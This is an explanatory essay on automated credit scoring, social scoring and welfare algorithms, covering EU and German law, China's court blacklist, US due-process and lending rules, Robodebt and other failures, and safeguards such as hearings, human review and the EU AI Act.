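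### The right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good, according to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested that an agency might tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. The agency doesn't have to publish its algorithm. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

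A German case shows how little some people had been told about their credit scores. In 2023, SCHUFA sent a man a table of the scores it had reported about him. The probabilities of repayment it had given one bank ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and SCHUFA did not explain why they varied. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the Federal Court of Justice's October ruling on his case. The court held that if the scores counted as automated decisions, SCHUFA must explain how it rates and weights the types of data, and address anything obviously puzzling, such as the variation in his scores.

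The man still had to show that a score had affected him, which is difficult for someone who can't see how a bank makes its decisions, so the court eased the burden of proof. If SCHUFA sent a company his score and the company turned him down at around the same time, courts will presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA can cast doubt on that presumption. This makes the 2023 ruling much more useful to ordinary borrowers. But the man has not yet won, because the judges sent his case and three similar ones back to a court in Dresden.

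### SCHUFA's new score and Germany's new law

In March 2026, SCHUFA replaced a scoring method that used about 250 criteria with one that uses 12. The new score runs from 100 to 999, and consumers see the same number as companies. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score. Anyone can now add up the points, which is an improvement but also makes it easier to see what the score rewards.

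| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment defaults | 100, for a default since settled | 264, for none |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0, if under six months | 81, from 15 years |
| Account and card inquiries in past year | 0, for three or more | 117, for none |
| Inquiries outside banking in past year | 0, for four or more | 99, for none or one |

A 22-year-old may have paid every bill, but if she got her first credit card two months ago and has had three separate account or card inquiries in the past year, she scores 198 points less on those two criteria than someone with a 15-year-old card and no inquiries. A settled default lowers a score by at most 164 points. SCHUFA says that it counts inquiries within 28 days only once and that people who apply for many accounts and cards default more often. That may well be true on average, but she can't change the age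 of her card by behaving responsibly.

vzbv collected complaints from people whose rating fell when the method changed, although their finances had not. One man with more than €300,000 in liquid savings and no debts scored 695. Others said they had lost points for switching to a cheaper provider. These were unusually striking cases from advice centres, so they don't show how common such drops are.

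The German parliament passed a new scoring law in April 2026, which took effect on 20 November. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) allows automated scoring under these conditions:

- Agencies may not use a person's age, sex, name, address data, social network data or bank account payments, or sensitive data such as ethnicity and health.
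- An unpaid debt can count only if there is good evidence for it, such as a court judgment, the debtor's acknowledgement, or two written reminders and a warning that she did not dispute.
- People can ask which criteria an agency used, how it weighted the most important ones, how much the score can predict and who received it.
- They can contest a decision based on a score and have a human make it.

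The law bans the use of age, but the age of a credit card can still serve as a rough substitute. SCHUFA has also used how long people have lived at their address, and the law doesn't specify whether that is "address data".

The ban also has limited reach. According to Germany's data protection authorities (Datenschutzkonferenz, *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten*, 2026), the new section applies directly only to automated decisions under Article 22. Where a score informs a human decision, companies should take the banned categories into account when they judge whether using the data is justified. This weaker requirement gives lenders a reason to describe their decisions as human ones.

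It is also unclear how thorough the human decisions will be. In the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), lawmakers guessed that people would contest about 20,000 scores a year, and estimated that each would take companies 15 minutes, including gathering data and writing a reply. That is enough time to correct a wrongly recorded debt, but probably not to reconsider whether someone with a short credit history is a good risk.

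### China has no single score for its citizens

China has no national score that rises with a citizen's good deeds and falls with criticism of the Communist Party, though many people outside the country believe one exists. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum has argued since 2017, from translations of the government's documents, that "social credit" is an official label for many separate records and lists. Drinhausen and Brussee (2021), in a report for the German research institute MERICS, also found a fragmented system that dealt mainly with companies.

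| Part of the system | Who runs it | Whom it covers | Main consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial records | Central bank | Borrowers | Lenders may refuse a loan or charge more |
| Company ratings | Regulators, such as the tax authority | Businesses | More or fewer inspections, easier or harder access to public contracts |
| Local point schemes | Some cities | Residents, often volunteers | Mostly small rewards |
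| Court blacklist | Courts | People and companies that defy judgments | Limits on travel, spending and credit |

The confusion is understandable. The city of Rongcheng started residents at 1,000 points and adjusted the total for conduct, and foreign reporters often treated its scheme as a preview of a national one. Ant Group, a private company, also ran Sesame Credit, an optional score that could let users rent a bicycle without a deposit. The central government later restricted cities, saying in 2019 that they could use personal scores for rewards but not for punishments, and in December 2020 that penalties needed a basis in law.

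The popular idea of a universal score influenced debate about the EU's ban on social scoring. It also draws attention away from the court blacklist, which has much harsher effects than the local points.

### The court blacklist

Chinese courts have long had trouble making people obey judgments, so a worker who won a case over unpaid wages might never get the money. In 2013, the Supreme People's Court created a public list of people and companies that defy judgments. A judge can add someone who is able to pay but refuses, hides assets or otherwise evades enforcement. People who cannot pay are not supposed to be listed.

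A blacklisted person can't fly, take the fastest trains, stay in luxury hotels, buy property or send their children to expensive private schools. Courts can impose the same spending limits on someone who hasn't paid but isn't on the blacklist, including someone who has run out of money. Ticket buyers have to give an identity number, so software can match them to the list exactly.

The authorities said the restrictions had blocked about 27 million purchases of air tickets and 6 million of high-speed train tickets by mid-2019. These figures count attempts, and one person can make many. The Financial Times reported that the list had about 8.5 million people on it in late 2023, up from 5.7 million in early 2020. It may have begun to shrink in 2024, when, according to the court's own figures, courts made about 2.46 million new entries, 23 per cent fewer than the year before, and removed about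 2.82 million.

A debtor can get off the list in several ways:

- If he pays, completes a settlement or gets the creditor to ask for his removal, the court should delete his name within three working days.
- Listings for evasion normally last two years, though a court can add one to three years in serious cases. A person who can pay but refuses has no fixed end date.
- If he thinks the listing is a mistake, he can ask the court to correct it. The court has 15 days to review the request, and he can appeal a refusal to a higher court, but he stays on the list while he waits.

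Since late 2019, courts can also give people one to three months' grace before listing them, and briefly lift travel limits for emergencies such as a relative's funeral. The government announced broader changes in 2025, including simpler ways to repair a record and shorter periods for publishing minor violations. The central bank then offered a one-time amnesty on its separate loan records. It would hide records from 2020 to 2025 of overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan if the borrower repaid the debts by the end of March 2026.

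The blacklist is deliberately coercive, but much of it serves a purpose that other countries share. German courts also keep a register of debtors, which credit agencies can consult. China goes further by restricting travel unrelated to the debt and shaming people publicly. A ban on fast trains may make it harder for a salesman to earn what he owes. Most debtors in China have no personal bankruptcy procedure to cancel debts they can't pay, although Shenzhen introduced one in 2021.

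Courts can also blacklist people over speech if the judgment being enforced penalizes it. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that a court had blacklisted the lawyer Li Xiaolin because it considered his apology in a defamation case insincere. He found out when he tried to buy a plane ticket home from a work trip.

### Who is wrongly refused credit?

Lenders rarely find out how many of the people they refuse would have repaid. Karlan and Zinman (2010) got around this in South Africa by persuading a lender to reconsider 787 applicants it had narrowly rejected, and to approve a random selection of them. Six to twelve months later, those offered loans were more likely to have a job and less likely to have gone hungry. There was also some evidence that the loans were profitable, so the lender's old cutoff had probably been too strict. The interest rate was about 200 per cent a year, so the results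 may not apply to cheaper credit.

Some refusals come from errors. In a 2013 US Federal Trade Commission study, about 1,000 people checked their credit reports with help. One in five got an error corrected, and about 5 per cent had errors serious enough to move them into a worse risk category. Germany has no comparable figure. In *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026), the German federal government told parliament that it had no information on how many credit agency entries were wrong.

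A larger group has accurate records that contain very little. People with "thin files" include the young, recent immigrants and those who have avoided debt. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated in 2025 that about 7 million American adults had no credit record in 2020, and that roughly 25 million more had one that was too thin or old to score. (Its earlier estimate of 26 million people without any record, for 2010, was much too high, but remains in circulation.)

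Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that American credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their files contain less information. Suppose two women would each repay with odds of 60 to 1. One has a long record, so the lender can see that she is likely to repay. The other has a thin file and gets the average score of everyone with a file like hers, perhaps 580. The lender refuses her even though its formula contains no prejudice. Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half the gap in mortgage approvals between disadvantaged groups and others.

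### Can machine learning or other data help?

A more flexible model can find patterns that a simple scorecard misses, but it can't recover information that isn't in the file. Fuster and colleagues (2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions on American mortgages and found that the machine-learning models were somewhat more accurate overall, but that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from them. Better accuracy helps people whom the old model scored too low and hurts those it scored too high.

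New sources of data, such as bank account records, are more promising. FinRegLab, an American research group, found in 2019 that the money going in and out of accounts predicted repayment about as well as traditional credit scores at several lenders, and that combining the two worked best. Bank records can help someone who has never borrowed but has paid rent on time for years.

The new German law forbids scoring agencies from using this kind of data. Lawmakers had a good reason, since account payments can reveal a person's illnesses, religion or politics. The industry association Bitkom (2026) objected that a ban without exceptions on address and account data would hamper fraud prevention and harm consumers. The committee largely answered the objection about fraud by saying that fraud checks such as address matching fall outside the ban. The objection about harm to consumers is stronger,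 at least for people with little credit history. Banks can still look at income and spending when they assess a loan, but a young person can't use her account history to improve the score that a phone company sees.

Some other data also predict default well, but their use is harder to justify. Berg and colleagues (2020) studied about 270,000 purchases at a German online shop and found that traces such as a customer's type of device, email provider and time of purchase predicted default slightly better than a credit agency's score. These traces also predicted default among customers with no score. Customers whose email address contained their own name were about 30 per cent less likely to default. A shop that relied on such traces would help some people without a credit history, but it would refuse others over habits that have no obvious connection with paying bills. Customers who learned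 that the shop checked email addresses for names could also open a new account, which would make the predictions less accurate.

### American rules on refusals and unequal outcomes

American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, a lender has 30 days to give a refused applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't say only that she fell short of the required score. If a credit score contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to give her the score and the main factors that lowered it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that lenders have these duties even if their models are too complex to explain. The duties come from the statutes and their rules, so they apply with or without the bureau's guidance.

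This is more practical than the European right in one respect, because the applicant receives the notice without having to prove that the decision was automated. But even an accurate reason, such as "length of credit history", may leave her with nothing to do except wait.

US protection against unequal outcomes in lending has weakened. Intentional discrimination by race or sex remains illegal. Regulators also used to apply a "disparate impact" test, under which a neutral rule could be unlawful if it harmed one group much more than others and the lender either lacked a sufficient business need for it or could have met that need in a less harmful way. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases the lowest priority. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact.

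Supporters of the change argue that the act never mentions effects, and that the threat of lawsuits pushes lenders to manage their figures by race. Without the test, though, a lender has less reason to look for an equally accurate model that refuses fewer minority applicants. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the separate Fair Housing Act in 2015, so mortgage applicants can still bring them. States can act too. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. Among other claims, the state said Earnest put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college.

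## Safeguards against automated exclusion, tested against the cases

American lenders have to explain a refusal, but they don't have to lend while the applicant disputes it. Someone already living on a benefit needs more protection, because she may run out of money before anyone hears her side.

### A hearing before the payment stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York City violated the constitutional right to due process by cutting off welfare recipients before giving them a full hearing. The city gave recipients seven days' notice and let them object in writing, but held the full hearing only after their payments had stopped. The court reasoned that a person wrongly cut off would have nothing to live on while she fought the decision. Before ending benefits, an agency now had to give the recipient its reasons in time for her to prepare, and let her speak,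 present evidence and question witnesses. Someone impartial then had to decide on that evidence and give reasons.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court limited its earlier ruling by letting the government stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because those benefits did not depend on poverty. Courts now weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to go wrong, how much another safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost. Evidence that a program makes many mistakes should therefore help a claimant, if she can get it.

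Idaho cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities in 2011 and refused to reveal the formula it had used, calling it a trade secret. The adults' lawyers eventually obtained it and learned that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records as unusable and built the formula on the rest. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the budgets were unreliable enough to violate due process.

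In Arkansas, an algorithm replaced nurses' judgment about how many hours of home care people needed. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Questioning in court revealed that the software company had coded cerebral palsy wrongly. But the state's Supreme Court upheld an order against the algorithm in 2017 because the state had not properly announced the new rule. In principle, the state could have announced the same algorithm correctly and used it again.

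A hearing is of little use if nobody present can explain the number at issue, but it can work very well when the question is simpler. In Australia's jobs framework, officials dismissed 27 per cent of the reported failures they investigated after talking to the person. If they had made those phone calls before the suspensions, about 4,900 payments need not have stopped.

Notice protects people only if it reaches them. Michigan's MiDAS sent questionnaires to dormant accounts and treated a failure to reply as fraud. A better rule would require the agency to try another way of contacting people and forbid it to count an unanswered message as evidence against them.

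### Paying people while they appeal

Medicaid recipients who ask for a hearing in time can generally keep their coverage until the decision, although the state may recover the cost if they lose. Under Australia's jobs framework, people get their money back only after they win.

Suppose an agency wants to stop 1,000 payments of $800 a fortnight, and it is wrong in 27 per cent of cases. If everyone appeals and each appeal takes four weeks, continuing the payments during the appeals costs $1.6 million. Of this, $432,000 goes to the 270 people who were entitled to it. The remaining $1,168,000 goes to people who were not, and the agency will recover only part of it. If payments stop during the appeals, those 270 people each go four weeks without $1,600 that the agency owes them.

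Halving the length of appeals would halve both sums. Continued payment therefore gives the agency a financial reason to decide quickly, whereas under the Australian arrangement a slow appeal costs it very little. But people who lose their appeals are left with a debt, and fear of this may keep some people with good cases from appealing.

### Legal authority and the burden of proof

Requiring a clear legal basis would have stopped Robodebt in 2015 if anyone outside the two departments had checked for one. Australia still authorises automation law by law. In *Use of automated decision making by government* (2024), the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of primary legislation that allow it, some with detailed safeguards and others with none.

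Newer laws get more scrutiny. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), guidance from the lawyers who draft federal bills, warns that Senate committees will ask whether a computer would be making decisions that need judgment, such as whether someone has made "reasonable efforts". The jobs framework went wrong over a similar judgment when its software kept cancelling payments after Parliament had changed "must" to "may". The Office's *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026) adds that new provisions should include transparency requirements and safeguards, but neither document fixes the older laws.

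Requiring a legal basis does not protect people when the law itself is harsh. Dutch judges believed the law required the all-or-nothing rule, and the Australian and American legislatures voted for income management and work requirements.

Keeping the burden of proof on the agency would probably have done the most to prevent Robodebt, because income averaging alone could not have proved a debt. In Telangana, officials would have had to show that Bismillah Bee's husband owned the car.

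The objection that only the claimant knows her own affairs is a good reason to ask her for payslips when she applies, but a much weaker reason to demand them five years later, when she may have thrown them away on official advice. Better data can also make the agency's burden easier to meet. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office each payday, so officials rarely need to guess how a year's pay was spread.

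Proportionate recovery limits the damage when the other protections fail. It would have cut the Dutch cleaner's debt from €10,800 to €180. The government could still impose larger penalties on people whose fraud it had proved. The rule would have helped few of Robodebt's victims, though, because many of them owed nothing.

### Testing, registers and audits

Checking whether a system makes serious mistakes can take very little work. If 5 per cent of its debts are wrong, a random sample of 59 has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of containing at least one wrong debt. Working out those 59 debts independently from proper pay records might take a few weeks. At the US Social Security Administration, a sample of 25 names was enough to show that the list of 2.7 million people was badly wrong.

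However, Robodebt also had trials. Officials learned from the trials that most people did not respond, and still launched the scheme. A test protects people only if someone compares the software's answers with the correct ones and the agency has said in advance what result would make it cancel the launch. Amsterdam, which cancelled its launch, came closest to meeting these conditions.

Public registers tell people which systems exist. From 10 December 2026, the privacy policies of Australian agencies and many companies must disclose any use of software to make or largely determine decisions that seriously affect people, according to Mondaq. This will probably be more useful to lawyers and journalists than to claimants, few of whom read privacy policies. A register would have done little about Robodebt, which the press was already covering widely by the end of 2016. It would have exposed the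 Dutch fraud blacklist only if the tax authority had chosen to list it.

Independent audits have a better record of finding faults, but auditors often depend on what agencies tell them. In 2017, Australian officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt, and the Dutch tax authority gave its regulator false information about nationality data. Auditors need the power to obtain the code, the data and the original legal advice. Even then, they may be unable to force a change, as Australia's auditors found with the Cashless Debit Card.

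### Halting a system that keeps losing

Robodebt's managers lost cases in 2017, corrected those debts and kept using income averaging. A halting rule could require an agency that has lost, say, five times on the same point to appeal or suspend the method within 28 days. An appeal would have made the legal question public, and a suspension would have ended the averaging about two years earlier.

A rule that suspends a scheme after a run of tribunal losses would have to count cases that the agency concedes, since the department recalculated Masterton's debt to zero to avoid a ruling. The tribunal would also have to publish its decisions so that outsiders could count the losses. Australia's new Administrative Review Tribunal, which opened in October 2024, has a panel for cases of wider importance, but a run of losses does not automatically suspend a scheme. In the Netherlands, such a rule would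 have had no effect before 2019, because the benefits office kept winning its cases.

Someone also has to decide when the system can restart. In October, days before the penalties resumed, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that the department responsible for the jobs framework said the necessary software changes and better guidance were "being put in place". Advocates replied that the government had not shown the faults were fixed. An outside body could have settled the dispute by testing the software first, but the department itself decided to restart the system.

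### Do human reviewers correct the software?

Nearly every law on automated decisions relies on human review, including Article 22 of the EU's privacy law. The experiments give mixed results.

People who rely on software tend to stop looking for problems it misses. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) had students monitor the instruments of a simulated aircraft. Students without an automated aid caught 97 per cent of a set of problems, while those whose aid failed to report the same problems caught only 59 per cent, although both groups had the same gauges.

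Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked about 550 people online to predict whether defendants would be arrested again or miss court if released before trial. Participants who saw a risk score still made worse predictions than the score alone, and they couldn't tell how accurate the score was. Seeing the score also raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. The participants were amateurs with a few facts about each defendant, so trained officials might do better.

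Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that participants were equally likely to follow both. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. An earlier account from EU Policy Lab (2024) said that participants largely ignored the advice. Both accounts can be true, because people can follow fair and biased advice equally often without following either very often. Either way, the participants failed to distinguish fair advice from biased advice, which is the job the law gives human overseers.

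The most encouraging evidence comes from a randomised trial in real child protection work, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). The trial, with a sample of 4,681, gave workers an algorithm to help them decide which cases to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent. The workers shifted investigations towards children in more danger without mechanically following the predictions, and Grimon and Mills calculate that workers and algorithm together would do better than full automation. These workers had their own information and were free to disagree with the algorithm, whereas an official who sees only a name and a red flag has much less to add.

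According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an overseer must know that she is allowed to override the software, and her training should include cases where it is known to be wrong. She also needs to see what drove the result and how confident the system is. Overriding it must not hurt her career, which is hard to guarantee in an office that measures how many files she closes. The same book describes a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool and then gradually returned to their old habits, so an agency can't assume that reviewers will behave in their second year as they did in the first month.

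The time needed for human review is easier to calculate. The model in the Amsterdam section flagged 1,250 of 10,000 claimants. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take one full-time official 625 hours, or about 17 weeks. At two minutes each, the official could finish in just over a week but could do little more than agree with the model.

An agency can test whether its reviewers catch the software's mistakes by adding cases with known errors to their work and counting how many they find. It can also compare the share of flags that reviewers reject with the error rate found in random checks. If a third of flags are wrong and reviewers reject only one in a hundred, they are approving nearly all of the wrong ones.

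### An algorithm that assessors could not overrule

In November 2025, Australia made the opposite choice for home care for older people. An assessor talks to the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which decides how much government-funded care the person gets. The assessor can't change the result, even when sure it is wrong. Liao reported in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early official guidance had promised an override, but the government removed it before launch and never trialled the algorithm. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove the override dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget.

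People had asked for 989 reviews by early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. The department had finished 606. It upheld the original decision in 92 cases and changed or set it aside in 132, so people won 59 per cent of those 224 reviews. Most of the other applicants had withdrawn their requests or had no legal standing. Few of the people assessed ask for a review, so that figure is not the algorithm's overall error rate, but it is a strong argument for letting the assessor correct a mistake while she is still with the person.

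The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in April, which the Australian Human Rights Commission supported in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). The Senate then passed a bill to restore the override, but Labor opposed it and was expected to defeat it in the lower house. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, instead agreed to reviews in extenuating circumstances, according to AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*. The algorithm still makes the final funding decision, although assessors can change its inputs.

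### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some uses of AI and regulates others as "high-risk". The ban on social scoring covers companies as well as governments. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that it applies when an AI system rates people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to one of two results:

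- People get worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.
- The treatment is unjustified, or out of proportion to what they did.

The ban can still apply when a human makes the final decision, if the score played a large enough part. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a tax authority that uses low income or nationality to rate child benefit recipients' fraud risk, which is very close to the Dutch case. Ordinary credit scoring is allowed if it uses relevant financial data and treats people proportionately. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, and the Future of Privacy Forum did not yet know of any enforcement of the ban. The ban probably wouldn't reach a list like China's court blacklist, because judges add people to it for defying a particular judgment.

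The high-risk duties matter more for everyday decisions. They cover AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits or to reduce, stop or reclaim them, and AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. It is less clear whether they cover a model that only picks claims for investigation, like Amsterdam's. Developers must manage risks and check their data. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't explicitly require that these people have enough time for the task, though "support" could include it.

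*Article 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires public bodies and users of credit scoring, among others, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system. They have to describe who could be harmed and how, how humans will oversee the system, and how people can complain. They must send the results to a regulator but don't need its approval, so an agency can document a serious risk and launch the system anyway.

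The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties. It cites late technical standards, late national regulators and the extra costs that would result.

| Rule or system | When it applies |
| --- | --- |
| Ban on social scoring | Since 2 February 2025 |
| New benefit and credit systems | From 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Public authorities' systems already in use by then | By 2 August 2030, or from the first significant design change |
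| Private credit systems already in use by then | Only after a significant design change |

A welfare agency that launches a model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting the high-risk duties, and a lender that never redesigns its model might never have to meet them. The amendments also let organisations reuse parts of their data protection assessments, which could reduce duplicate work but might also encourage copying.

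Organisations that use high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This change would have been useful to Amsterdam, but the regulation states that the permission creates no duty to look for bias.

A bigger gap is that the Act covers only AI, which it defines as systems that infer how to produce their outputs. It isn't meant to cover software that carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging would almost certainly fall outside it, and MiDAS's fixed decision trees probably would too. Rae defended the aged care tool by telling the Australian parliament that "there is no artificial intelligence" in it. He may well be right, but a wrong classification affects an older woman in the same way whatever the software is called. A law covering any software that reduces or stops support would avoid disputes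 over whether the software counts as AI.

### Australia's planned framework

Australia has promised a law of this broader kind but has not passed one. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended such a law in July 2023. The government consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* announced that the Attorney-General would develop a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies. The announcement mentions fair, accurate and transparent decisions but doesn't say what agencies would have to do or by when.

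The public-sector union has called for a halt until safeguards exist. A halt to all automated decisions would delay approval of routine claims, which could hurt the people it is meant to protect. A halt limited to decisions that reduce or stop a payment would avoid this, though some overpayments would grow in the meantime.

Independent MP Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, introduced on 7 September, is more specific than the government's announcement. It would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, give people a fast review, and let humans override high-risk decisions. Bills from independents rarely become law, but this one gives the government a draft to amend.

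### Cost, delay, fraud and false reassurance

Hearings and reviews need staff, and money spent on them is not available for benefits. Skimping on them was a false economy in Robodebt, which cost more than twice what it saved, but that won't be true of every system. An agency can limit the cost by letting software approve payments alone and requiring a human only for denials. This also answers most of the objection that safeguards slow down payment.

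Fraud is a serious concern. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion of unemployment benefits during the pandemic, when states were paying quickly with weak checks. Much of it involved false or stolen identities, which an agency can look for before the first payment even if recipients have a right to a hearing later. That right could, however, make agencies more suspicious of new applicants. Justice Hugo Black predicted in his dissent in *Goldberg* that if governments couldn't easily remove recipients, they would investigate applicants exhaustively before accepting them.

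Formal checks can also make a bad policy look respectable. Ministers defended Robodebt with the Ombudsman's 2017 report, and the Dutch benefits office cited the judgments in its favour. Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they give false reassurance, because people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He proposed requiring agencies first to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. This seems right, and the experiments above show that such evidence can be collected.

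### When the government means to do it

Most of these safeguards depend on officials wanting to avoid cutting off the wrong people. A government that wants to hurt particular people can get around them, and governments have done so in several ways.

| Safeguard | How a determined government gets round it |
| --- | --- |
| Clear legal basis | It passes a law or declares an emergency, as Canada did |
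| Human review | It finds someone else to enter the data, as happened with the US death file |
| Notice and a hearing | It acts first, so that people find out when their money stops |
| Public register | It leaves the system off |
| Testing and audit | It withholds the results, or uses them to aim more accurately |

A hearing is also a limited safeguard. It can establish that the bank froze the wrong man's account, but a man who did join the protest has no factual mistake to point to. He needs a judge who can decide whether the government may take his money for protesting.

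Safeguards work best against deliberate exclusion when they require the agreement of someone the government doesn't control. An Ontario court considered the freeze on the convoy's donations before it happened, but the courts that later ruled against the emergency did so nearly two years too late to help the account holders. Technical controls can help in the same way. If the death file had accepted no entry without a death certificate, officials would have had to forge 6,100 certificates, and many more people would have had to take part. Legal protection for staff who refuse to take part makes such controls harder to bypass. Keeping cash and forbidding programmable money leaves people some way to pay if the other safeguards fail.

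None of these safeguards is certain to work against a government with a lasting majority and compliant courts, and they do little for the judges of the International Criminal Court, who have no vote in the country that sanctioned them. But a legislature can make a sudden freeze much harder to sustain by changing what happens by default. Canada could let police freeze an account for 48 hours, after which the bank must automatically release the money unless a judge has extended the order. Under that rule, the government would have had to justify each freeze in 2022 to a judge within two days, while the protesters still needed the money.
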